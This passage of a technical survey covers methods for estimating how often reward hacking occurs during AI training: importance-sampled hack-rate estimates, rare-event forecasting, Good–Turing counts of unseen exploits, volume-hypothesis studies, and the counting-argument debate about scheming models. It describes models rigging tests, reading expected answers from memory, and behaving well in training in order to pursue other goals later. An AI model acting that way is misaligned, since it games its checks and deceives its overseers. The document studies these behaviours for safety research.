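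Fine-tuning without reasoning was meant to keep the donor's style of reasoning close to the original, and it largely did. Five-word prefixes from this related donor had an average log-probability of −15.8 under the studied model, compared with −28.8 for prefixes written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and −44.5 for prefixes from a donor based on a Qwen model. The gap between the two donors is a factor of about 3 trillion in probability. The related donor's prefixes led to a hack 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for Claude's.

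EleutherAI compared the estimates with hack rates measured by plain sampling:

| Checkpoint | Estimate | Measured hack rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 97,000 times too low |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ | 60 times too low |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ | 90,000 times too low |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻² | 35 times too low |
| 44 | 1.2 × 10⁻² | 6.6 × 10⁻² | 5.5 times too low |
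| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 4 times too high |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 | 2.5 times too high |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 | 1.8 times too high |

The estimates come within a factor of four of the measured rates only at the last three checkpoints, where hacks are common enough to count in a few dozen responses. Even there, the estimates exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. The measured rate at checkpoint 1 is uncertain because it comes from two hacks in about 10,000 attempts, but that could explain perhaps a tenfold error, not a 97,000-fold one.

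An error this large would reverse a decision. A laboratory that trusted the first estimate would expect 0.003 hacks in a million rollouts and might conclude that the run was safe, but at the measured rate it should expect 290.

The cause is the same as in the example with hacks A and B. EleutherAI took the hacks it had found by plain sampling and searched their reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". No such word appeared in three of the four hacks at checkpoint 6, 62.5% of the 56 at checkpoint 15, and 17% of the 192 at checkpoint 44. Most of the early hacks therefore looked accidental. The model reasoned about the problem normally and happened to write code that triggered the flaw in the tests. The donor's prefixes start on exploits almost at once, so they rarely lead to accidental hacks. An accidental hack earns the same reward as a deliberate one, so training can reinforce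 both equally.

The method did better on four exploit types that seem to need more deliberate planning, such as reading the expected answers out of the test program's memory. For these, the estimate at checkpoint 25 was 0.08% and the measured rate was 0.10%. Plain sampling had found no hacks of these types at earlier checkpoints, so the accuracy of the earlier estimates is unknown.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI tested whether the slope of the estimates over the first few checkpoints predicted which exploit types would later pass a 10% hack rate. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen type that passed 10% had a steeper slope than one that did not, so guessing gives 0.5. Reasoning interpolation scored 0.90 with two checkpoints and 1.00 with three, while Claude's prefixes scored 0.27 and 0.52.

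This test was easy, as EleutherAI acknowledges. Of the 16 cases, six passed 10% and ten did not, but eight of those ten came from control models trained on unrelated data. The test therefore mostly checked whether the slope could distinguish a model trained on exploits from models that were not. Only two cases show that it can distinguish exploit types within one model. The model also learned the exploits by supervised training on examples, whereas in reinforcement learning it would first have to find a hack. Finally, the donor had already been shown the exploits it was meant to detect, and a laboratory monitoring a real run may not know which ones to look for.

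### Low-probability estimation

The general problem of estimating probabilities too small to count has been studied mostly in much simpler settings. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced it for language models under the name low-probability estimation. Wu and Hilton pointed out that a sample with no hits can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

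"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" studies how often a given token is the top prediction of a transformer with one, two or four layers when the input is a random string of tokens. Running each model on 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, identified tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method was then allowed only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

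Two of the methods used importance sampling and searched for inputs that produce the token. Two others used the model's internal activations and needed no example of the model producing the token. The better of these, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns n real activations into n² artificial ones. It then counts how many of the artificial activations would produce the token. Importance sampling gave the best results, followed by quadratic logit decomposition, and both beat plain sampling.

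Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that need no examples because a search can fail completely. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A hack whose trigger no search can find would pose the same difficulty.

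Their experiments are very different from reward hacking. In the experiments, the event is a single token, all the randomness is in the input, and the input tokens are independent of each other. In reward hacking, the event might be a rigged test, which is a long piece of text that a model produces by chance in response to a sensible prompt.

How to score such estimates is a question in itself. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability p and an estimate e is

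p/e − log(p/e) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and importance sampling often returned zero. To avoid infinite losses, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero and has a setting that controls how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates.

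That setting can change which method performs best. Parulekar and Liu developed an estimator that works in stages, much as a one-in-a-million event can be broken into six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. With roughly equal penalties, it beat quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and about tied with it on the two-layer model. With heavy penalties for underestimates, quadratic logit decomposition won because it tends to overestimate. A laboratory that wants to certify a training run as safe has good reason to prefer an estimator that errs on the high side, but EleutherAI's early estimates erred on the low side.

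Yang and colleagues report the error that 95% of estimates stay within, because an average over a few runs can easily miss the occasional huge mistake.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Another approach is to measure hack rates that are large enough to count and extrapolate to those that are too small. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this across prompts in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour of interest. Every prompt in a small test set may have a low elicitation probability, but the worst of a million prompts may have a much higher one.

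They convert each elicitation probability P into a score,

ψ = −log(−log P),

which rises with P. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the share of prompts scoring above a high value ψ follows

log(share above ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

with a negative. This is the tail of a Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. Setting the share to 1/n then gives the score to expect from the worst of n prompts,

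ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

For example, suppose that in a set of 1,000 coding problems the top 1% have hack rates above 0.01% and the top 0.1% have hack rates above 0.1%. On the fitted line, every tenfold increase in n multiplies −log P by the same factor, which here is 6.9/9.2 = 0.75. Two more tenfold increases reduce −log P to 5.2 and then 3.9, so the worst of 10,000 problems should have a hack rate of about 0.6% and the worst of 100,000 about 2%.

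Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with two Claude models and their base versions. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The method's forecasts were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time. If the 1.7 average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

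The forecast assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution, and that the test set reaches far enough into the tail for the straight line to hold. It also relies on only ten points, so a different test set can give a quite different line. No extrapolation can detect an isolated bad prompt. If one problem in 10,000 has a hack rate of 50% and the rest have none, the average p is 1 in 20,000. A test set of 1,000 problems has a 90% chance of missing the bad one, and the other scores would not reveal it.

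The method is also harder to apply to hacks than to dangerous instructions. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues chose one specific harmful answer or keyword and read its probability directly from the model, which takes a single calculation however small the probability is. A model can rig a test in too many ways to list, so a laboratory would have to sample responses to each problem, and a problem with no hacks in its sample would have no usable score. The method also forecasts the behaviour of the same model on more prompts, whereas predicting when hacking will begin requires a forecast for a model that changes.

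### When the logs contain no hacks

Importance sampling can also reuse old records. Before releasing a new recommendation system, companies often use the current system's logs to estimate how the new one would perform. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a post from August 2026, tested whether this works when the new policy is a reward hacker.

The policies were versions of a small Qwen model that played Wordle with 156 possible words. The proxy reward gave too much credit for letters in the wrong position, so a player could raise it by seeking such letters instead of solving the puzzle quickly. Seven attempts to produce a hacker by reinforcement learning failed. The author then trained policies to imitate a scripted player that exploited the proxy, and certified as hackers those whose proxy reward rose while their true score fell.

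The logs came from 2,000 games by a benign policy that made a random guess 15% of the time, so that every word had some chance of appearing. For each new policy, the author weighted the logged games and computed the effective sample size as a share of the total,

(Σw)² / (k · Σw²),

where k is the number of games and w their weights. It is 1 if all games count equally and close to zero if a few games carry nearly all the weight. The author had decided in advance to distrust any estimate with a share below 0.05.

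| New policy | Effective sample size | Proxy reward estimated from logs | Actual proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, slightly changed | 0.64 | 0.397 | 0.385 to 0.401 |
| Worse player, not a hacker | 0.12 | 0.365 | 0.355 |
| Better player | 0.03 | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| Mild hacker | 0.00 | 0.321 | 0.443 |
| Hacker that solved more games, but slowly | 0.00 | 0.507 | 0.524 |
| Hacker that rarely solved a game | 0.00 | 0.525 | 0.525 |

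All three certified hackers tested had an effective sample size of 0.00. The last estimate is exactly right, but only by luck. Someone with only the logs could not distinguish it from the mild hacker's estimate, which is far off.

Overlap technically held, because the random guesses gave every word a probability of at least about 1 in 1,000. But a game has up to six guesses, and their probabilities multiply. A game with two words that the benign policy would only guess at random has a chance of about one in a million, so it is unlikely to appear in a log of 2,000 games. The hackers chose such words for 15% to 16% of their guesses, compared with at most 5% for the benign policies. A coding session can involve thousands of choices, so this problem should be far worse there.

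The aim here was to evaluate a hacking policy from benign logs, whereas estimating p means finding out how often the benign policy hacks. Both face the same obstacle, because reweighting a log cannot supply hacking games that it doesn't contain.

An effective sample size near zero does not prove that a policy hacks. The better player also fell below the threshold, because it had moved far from the logged policy. When a hacker was compared with a benign policy at a similar distance, none of six statistics from the logs met the preset standard for detecting hacking itself. These results come from one small model and one run of each evaluation.

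One more hacker initially passed certification. Its true score had fallen by 0.051, but two repeats of the same recipe gave changes of −0.002 and +0.002. The author withdrew it as a winner's-curse result, since a noisy test had passed a candidate whose real effect was about zero. The author found the mistake partly because the model had failed to save to a nearly full drive and had to be retrained.

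### Hacks nobody has listed

Most of these methods need a definition of the event before they start. A laboratory may also want to know how much of p comes from kinds of hack that it has never seen. Ecologists face the same question when they ask how likely the next insect in a trap is to belong to a new species. The usual answer is the Good–Turing estimate,

probability of a new kind ≈ f₁/n,

where n is the number of observations and f₁ the number of kinds seen exactly once. To see why, set aside one observation at random. It belongs to a kind missing from all the others exactly when it is the only one of its kind, and the chance of picking such an observation is f₁/n.

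Suppose a laboratory labels 10,000 base responses and finds 57 hacks of six kinds, with counts of 40, 12, 2, 1, 1 and 1. The overall p is about 0.57%. Three kinds appeared only once, so the Good–Turing estimate for unseen kinds is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If the laboratory closed the six known loopholes and nothing else changed, roughly 0.03% of responses would still be hacks.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this idea to fuzzing, the automatic testing of software with huge numbers of generated inputs. In its main example, the fuzzer AFL tested an image-processing library, and each distinct path through the program counted as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the estimate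 fell to about 0.8 in a million. The estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input crashes the program in a new way, because such an input would count as a new species.

A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the number of unseen kinds as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. In the laboratory's example this gives 4.5 kinds, but the estimate is unreliable with counts this small. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes to check such formulas on artificial programs with a known answer.

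The guarantees for small probabilities are weak. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a theorem by David McAllester and Luis Ortiz, by which the estimate is within

1/n + 2.42 · √(log(4/γ)/n)

of the truth with probability at least 1 − γ. For 10,000 responses and 95% confidence, the margin is about 5 percentage points, on an estimate of 0.03%. The theorem covers every possible distribution, so the typical error is much smaller, but the laboratory can't rely on that.

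A tester who checks the estimate every day and stops when it looks low will also tend to underestimate the rate, because the estimate is sometimes low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) constructs an upper limit on the probability of a new failure that stays valid however often the tester checks it. A failure can count as new if the developer's existing fixes would not have prevented it. On the SWE-chat coding sessions, this limit was tighter than one based on Good–Turing, even when the Good–Turing limit made no allowance for repeated checks.

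These estimates cover only what the search can reach and the tester can recognize. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, gives the example of a phone app that fails only when the battery is low. A fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery will never find the fault, so its estimate leaves that fault out. Similarly, a count of hacks leaves out any that reviewers mistake for honest work and any that need a prompt outside the test set.

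The Good–Turing estimate also assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution, and many searches are designed to violate this assumption. AFL keeps the inputs that reached new paths and generates variations of them, so one discovery makes others more likely. Ten minutes into Böhme's example, AFL had covered 70.5% of the program's statements, and the ecologists' formula predicted that coverage would reach 71.7% in another five minutes. It reached 83.3%. Over longer periods the predictions were mostly within a percentage point, and in tests on six programs the estimates became more accurate as AFL ran for longer.

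Reinforcement learning adapts to what it finds more strongly than a fuzzer does, so a rewarded hack soon appears more than once. Late in a run, 9,000 of 10,000 rollouts might use the same hack, and there might be no hack that appears exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate would then be zero, even if the base policy had dozens of rare ways to hack that training never rewarded. Ecologists who search more heavily around each find correct for the uneven search with inverse weights. Those weights are hard to calculate for a training run because they depend on everything the run found earlier. Repeated sampling from a fixed base policy avoids this problem.

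## Sampling policies at random, and the choice of measure

The methods so far start from one base policy and estimate how often its outputs are hacks. In its widest sense, the base rate is the share of hacks in a whole policy space. Defining that share also requires a measure, which is a rule for how much each part of the space counts.

A toy coding agent meets problems at ten levels of difficulty, evenly spaced from x = −1 to x = 1. It has two weights, w and b. It rigs its tests if wx + b is above zero and otherwise works honestly. The share of such agents that rig their tests on at least one level depends on how one counts the agents.

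| What one counts | Share that rig at least one level |
|---|---|
| All 1,024 ways to choose "rig" or "honest" at ten levels | 99.9% |
| The 20 of those ways that some w and b produce | 95% |
| Random weights, both from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 | 75% |
| The same, but with a standard deviation of 0.1 for b | 97% |

Only one of the 1,024 behaviours is honest at every level, but it fills a quarter of the weight space in the third row because it occurs whenever b is below −|w|. The share of outputs that are hacks is different again. An agent that rigs its tests only at the hardest level counts in full towards all four shares, but if one task in 1,000 is that hard, hacks make up 0.1% of its outputs.

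Bertrand's paradox, a classic puzzle in geometry, has the same structure. It asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The question has no answer until someone specifies how to draw the chord, and *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) goes through three possibilities. The probability is 1/3 if the chord's two endpoints are picked at random, 1/2 if the chord is drawn perpendicular to a radius at a random point along it, and 1/4 if the chord's midpoint is picked at random inside the circle.

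For neural networks, the obvious way to choose a measure is to specify a procedure for sampling policies, such as drawing every weight from a normal distribution. The share of policies that hack the reward is then well defined, and a researcher can estimate it by running the procedure, although a different procedure may give a different share.

### Guessing the weights

Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, tested randomly sampled policies, without training them, on five standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart (CartPole). They used three small networks, with zero, one and two hidden layers of four units each. For each network and task, they drew 10,000 sets of weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, ran each resulting policy on the task 20 times, and averaged its scores.

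More than 3% of the networks without hidden layers solved CartPole. By the best-of-n formula, a hundred guesses are enough to solve it with 95% probability. Oller and colleagues concluded that the task is too easy to serve as a test of learning algorithms.

The other tasks were harder. The table gives the best average score among 10,000 random networks with two hidden layers. A bias is an extra weight that shifts a unit's output by a constant amount.

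| Task | Score that counts as solved | Best network without biases | Best network with biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 195 | 200.0 | 200.0 |
| Acrobot | −60 | −76.0 | −73.8 |
| Pendulum | −140 | −635.3 | −813.8 |
| MountainCar | −110 | −123.3 | −139.4 |
| MountainCarContinuous | 90 | 96.1 | 74.2 |

Good policies seem to fill less of a network's weight space when the network has biases, even though it can still do everything it could without them by setting them all to zero. On MountainCarContinuous, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, about ten of the 10,000 networks without biases scored 73.5 or more. With biases, the tenth-best network scored about zero. The shape of the weight distribution mattered much less, as uniform and bell-curve weights gave nearly the same results. A measure over weights can therefore be much more sensitive to some arbitrary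 choices than to others.

These figures are shares of high scorers, not of hacks, because Oller and colleagues recorded each network's score but not how it behaved. The difference matters on MountainCarContinuous, where the best of the 10,000 networks without hidden layers scored about zero. The car loses points for using its engine, so this network probably left the car almost still. Its score is too far below 90 to call this a hack, but a developer choosing among those 10,000 networks by score would have picked it.

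This kind of experiment would measure hacking if someone checked how the high scorers earned their scores. Suppose a researcher plants a loophole in CartPole, draws 10,000 random networks, and watches the 300 that reach the required score. If 30 of them use the loophole, high-scoring hacks occupy about 0.3% of the weight space and make up 10% of the high scorers. Neither figure needs a correction for selection, because no optimizer was used to produce the sample. The researcher would also have to watch some low scorers to catch hacks that failed.

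This works for networks with a few dozen weights. Oller and colleagues note that random guessing seems infeasible for the large networks that tasks with visual input require.

### Random tasks and random proxies

Karwowski and colleagues also sampled at random, but they sampled decision problems and rewards instead of policies. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. This figure measures how common the pattern is across tasks and proxies, not the share of policies that hack in any one task.

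The figure comes from a grid that they laid out in advance. It included square mazes with sides of 2 to 14 cells, mazes with a cliff along one edge, problems with random transitions between up to 512 states, and branching trees. For each kind they also varied how much the agent discounts later rewards and what fraction of the reward values they set to zero. They then drew a true reward R₀ and an unrelated reward R₁ and mixed them to get ten proxies,

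R_t = (1 − t)R₀ + tR₁,

with t running from 0, where the proxy equals the true reward, to 1, where the two are unrelated. In total this gave 30,400 data points.

Their geometric explanation shows why the spacing of t matters. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never act at random. A reward is a direction in this space, and full optimization leads to the corner furthest in that direction. The proxy and the true reward lead to the same corner until the angle between them passes a threshold. Beyond that threshold, the proxy leads to a different corner, and true reward can fall on the way there.

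The 19.3% therefore depends on how many proxies lie beyond the threshold. Suppose that true reward fell in 5% of experiments with close proxies and in 33.6% of those with distant ones. An even split between close and distant proxies would give 19.3%, and nine close proxies for every distant one would give 7.9%, even though each experiment would turn out the same. The choice of tasks has a similar effect. The grid has 26 combinations of size and reward type for ordinary mazes and 8 for mazes with a cliff, so if each combination had equally many runs, ordinary mazes would count about three times as much as cliff mazes. Karwowski and colleagues also found smaller falls for agents that care mostly about immediate reward, so a grid with more of those agents would have made the problem look milder.

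A fall in true reward is also not quite the same as a hack, because even a slight fall counts toward the 19.3%, including one that leaves the policy far better than it was at the start. Karwowski and colleagues use the figure to show that the problem is not confined to a few contrived examples, and it does show that.

Their small environments would be a good place to estimate the share of hacking policies directly, by drawing policies at random and scoring each on both rewards. A researcher would still have to choose a measure, because a policy can be described by its action probabilities in each state or by its position in the solid, and a uniform draw from one description is not uniform in the other.

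### If training found policies in proportion to their volume

The share of weight space that a type of policy fills would be better evidence about trained models if training tended to find policies in proportion to that share. Chiang and colleagues proposed something close to this in 2022, which they called the "volume hypothesis". They suggested that far more weight settings give networks that do well on new data than networks that merely fit the training data, and that this is why training ends up with the first kind.

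Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the proportionality on image classifiers. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error on small batches of examples. They trained networks a million times, from different random starting weights, to tell odd from even handwritten digits, stopping each run once the network classified all 10,000 training images correctly. They then recorded how each trained network labelled 100 further images. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, ways to label those images, and they treated each labelling as one function.

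For comparison, they needed the probability of each function among random networks that also fit the training images. Drawing random weights until a network fits 10,000 images would take too long, so they used a Gaussian process, a mathematical approximation to very wide random networks. The two distributions were very similar. The same few tens of functions out of 10^30 had 90% of the probability in both, and a function's two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten.

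Suppose that the same held for policies trained from random weights on a flawed reward. Training would then amount to drawing random weights until a policy scored highly. If V is the probability that a random draw falls in a given set,

share of training runs that hack = V(high-scoring hacks) / V(all high scorers).

Under this assumption, finished models are a random sample of the high scorers. If six of ten independent runs end in a hack, hacks fill about 60% of the high-scoring part of weight space, with a 95% interval from 26% to 88%. Multiplying by V(all high scorers) gives their share of the whole space. If one random network in a billion scores highly, that share is about 6 ten-billionths. An optimizer that samples high scorers in proportion to their volume can therefore return mostly hacks even when almost no policies hack. Each run is one draw, so reading thousands of outputs from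 a single trained model would not narrow the interval.

The agreement that Mingard and colleagues found is also compatible with large errors. If hacks filled half of the high-scoring space and training favoured them by a factor of ten, 91% of runs would hack. If training instead favoured honest policies by the same factor, 9% would.

### Evidence against proportionality

The match was much worse when Mingard and colleagues gave 20% of the training images random labels. The functions that both methods found had 99.3% of the probability under random sampling but only 24.3% under training, so most training runs produced other functions. The average error was 13.4% for training and 5.8% for random sampling. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the two methods agree only when some functions fill vastly more space than the rest, so that other influences on training hardly matter.

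Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that the two can differ even in matrix factorization, a simple setting often used as a stand-in for neural networks in theoretical work. They compared gradient descent with "guess and check", which draws random weights until it finds a set that fits the training data. As the model gets wider, guess and check does worse on new data, and gradient descent is provably better. Guess and check improves as the model gets deeper.

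Guess and check is also the most direct way to measure volume. If a researcher draws M networks to find N that fit the data, N/M estimates the share of weight space that fits, as *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) explains. The method is practical only for small training sets, because each added example rules out more networks.

That limit may explain why experiments on the volume hypothesis have disagreed. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, point out that the studies for and against it used training sets of different sizes. For training sets of intermediate size, they used a simulation method from physics to estimate how many settings of a binary network reach each combination of training and test accuracy. Gradient learning's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. This fits Mingard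 and colleagues' finding that the two sets of probabilities agreed more closely when they went from 1,000 to 20,000 training images.

It isn't clear which of these cases a flawed reward resembles. More data helps because it rules out functions that generalize badly. But a rigged test and a correct program earn the same reward on every problem with the same flaw, so adding more of these problems might never separate them. All these experiments also used supervised learning, in which the network sees the right answers, whereas reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the policy happens to try.

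None of these studies ran a direct test, though one seems feasible at the scale of CartPole. A researcher could plant a loophole, find the share of hacks among high-scoring random networks, and compare it with the share among a thousand networks trained from the same distribution of starting weights.

### The chance of drawing a language model

For networks too large to guess, Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate volume from the trained network outwards. They pick a random direction in weight space and measure how far the weights can move before the network's predictions differ from the original by 0.01 nats of KL divergence. Repeating this in many directions gives the size of the region of nearly identical behaviour, and weighting the region by the starting distribution gives the probability of hitting it at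 random. For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, the estimate is

1 in 10^360,000,000.

The calculation is very unstable. In the simplest version, each direction contributes its distance raised to the power of the number of weights. With 31 million weights, a direction that reaches 1% further counts more than 10^130,000 times as much. A few enormous contributions dominate the true average, and random sampling almost never finds them, so the simple estimate is usually too small by millions of orders of magnitude. Importance sampling has the same problem with rare kinds of hack, on a far smaller scale. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by favouring directions in which the network's behaviour changes slowly, but they don't know how far off the result still is.

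The region also covers only weights reachable in a straight line from the trained network without changing its behaviour, so it can miss distant settings that compute the same function. For instance, reordering the units in a hidden layer of 1,000 gives more than 10^2,500 equivalent networks, although that is negligible compared with a number that has 360 million zeros.

To apply such estimates to reward hacking, a researcher would compare the volume of a hacking network with that of an honest one. An error of 0.001% in an exponent of 360 million is 3,600 orders of magnitude, which would hide any plausible difference between the two volumes unless the errors in the two estimates nearly cancel. The researcher would then have to add up the volumes of all the hacking networks, not just the one that training found.

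One of their experiments comes close to such a comparison. They trained an image classifier to do well on its training images but badly on a separate set, and compared it with a normally trained one. The "poisoned" network resembles a hack because it scores well on the measure but fails at the task. By the end of training its region was smaller than the normal network's, although it had been larger for much of the run. If hacks behaved the same way, each hacking network would occupy a smaller region than one that does the task, but hacks could still occupy more space in total if there were enough different ones.

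Scherlis and Belrose think the strong form of the volume hypothesis is probably false for real networks. It holds that training samples weights exactly in proportion to prior probability and fit, but within a single low-error region, training squeezes the weights together much faster in some directions than in others, which distorts the proportions. They find a weaker form more plausible, in which the proportions hold between regions but not within them. This would be enough for the formula above if hacks and honest policies lie in separate regions.

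### The dispute over counting arguments

The argument that training will probably produce schemers, AIs that behave well in training in order to pursue other goals later, depends on the same choice of measure. In a 2023 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed the argument, which is that a great many goals would lead a model to scheme while only a narrow range would make it behave well for its own sake. One could similarly argue that we should expect exploits because more kinds of exploit than kinds of honest work score well under a flawed reward.

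Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would lead us to expect trained networks to fail on new data. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. About 10^430,096,561 functions agree with all the examples, and practically all of them get most of the other sums wrong, yet such networks do learn to add. Training can also produce functions that generalize badly, since other researchers deliberately trained networks that fit their training data almost perfectly and did no better than chance on new data.

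Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability unless there is a reason to favour some. As in Bertrand's paradox, the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. With only two categories, "hack" and "honest", the principle would put the base rate at 50% for any model and any task. The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes applying it only to the most fundamental variables, those that explain the others. Belrose and Pope don't accept this view, but they argue that even so it wouldn't justify counting goals, because a network's goals summarise its behaviour rather than cause it.

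Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that one should count programs or weight settings, not functions, because many programs can compute the same function. Suppose that every program is 1,000 bits long. A rule for addition takes up 100 bits, and the other 900 can be anything. A table that stores the training examples takes up 600 bits, and the other 400 determine its answers to new sums. The programs that use the table may compute 2^400 different functions, while those that use the rule all compute the same one. But 2^900 programs use the rule and only 2^400 use the table. Counting programs therefore correctly predicts that networks generalize, so the failure of a count over functions doesn't discredit a count over programs.

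A count over programs would give more weight to whichever is shorter, the hack or the honest solution. A line that always reports success is shorter than most honest solutions, so it would have a higher base rate than under a count over functions. But the lengths depend on the programming language. In a language with a built-in sort command, an honest sorting program may be as short as the hack.

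The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hubinger accepts that weight space would be the right place to count, and that nobody understands it well enough to do so for scheming. Belrose replies that a claim about which kind of network fills more weight space is empirical and could easily be false, and that using the real distribution of starting weights is no longer an appeal to indifference. They still disagree about whether counting over a simpler stand-in, such as short programs, is informative about networks until weight space is better understood. Experiments by Mingard and colleagues give some support to the idea that simple functions fill more weight space, but they don't show whether a schemer or a test-tamperer is simple in the relevant sense.

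Carlsmith defended a looser version of the argument, which doesn't assume equal probabilities. Suppose we know only that Bob ate out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. It would be odd to be confident that he didn't eat Chinese food. If we then learn that he once played golf in a city with far more cinemas than golf courses, we learn little about his taste in food. Similarly, Carlsmith argues, we learn little about scheming from the fact that networks don't overfit, unless someone can identify a bias in training that rules out both. He also asks what his critics would use instead of indifference when one of 1,000 townspeople is a murderer and there are no clues.

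This is a good reason to take a possibility seriously, but it yields a degree of belief rather than a frequency. Carlsmith says that direct evidence about what training favours should quickly outweigh the counts. Such evidence is much easier to get for reward hacking than for scheming, because researchers can sample a model's responses and label them.

In the comments on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a reader objected that the choice of measure hardly matters when nearly every reasonable one gives the same answer, in this case that friendly goals are a tiny share. Such agreement would be real evidence about the share, but the post's author replied with an example from biology which shows that the share can be a poor guide to what selection produces. Presumably very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet most animals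 that intelligent have legs because evolution favoured them. Someone who looked only at those animals and concluded that most such sequences code for legs would be making the onlooker's mistake about test-tampering.
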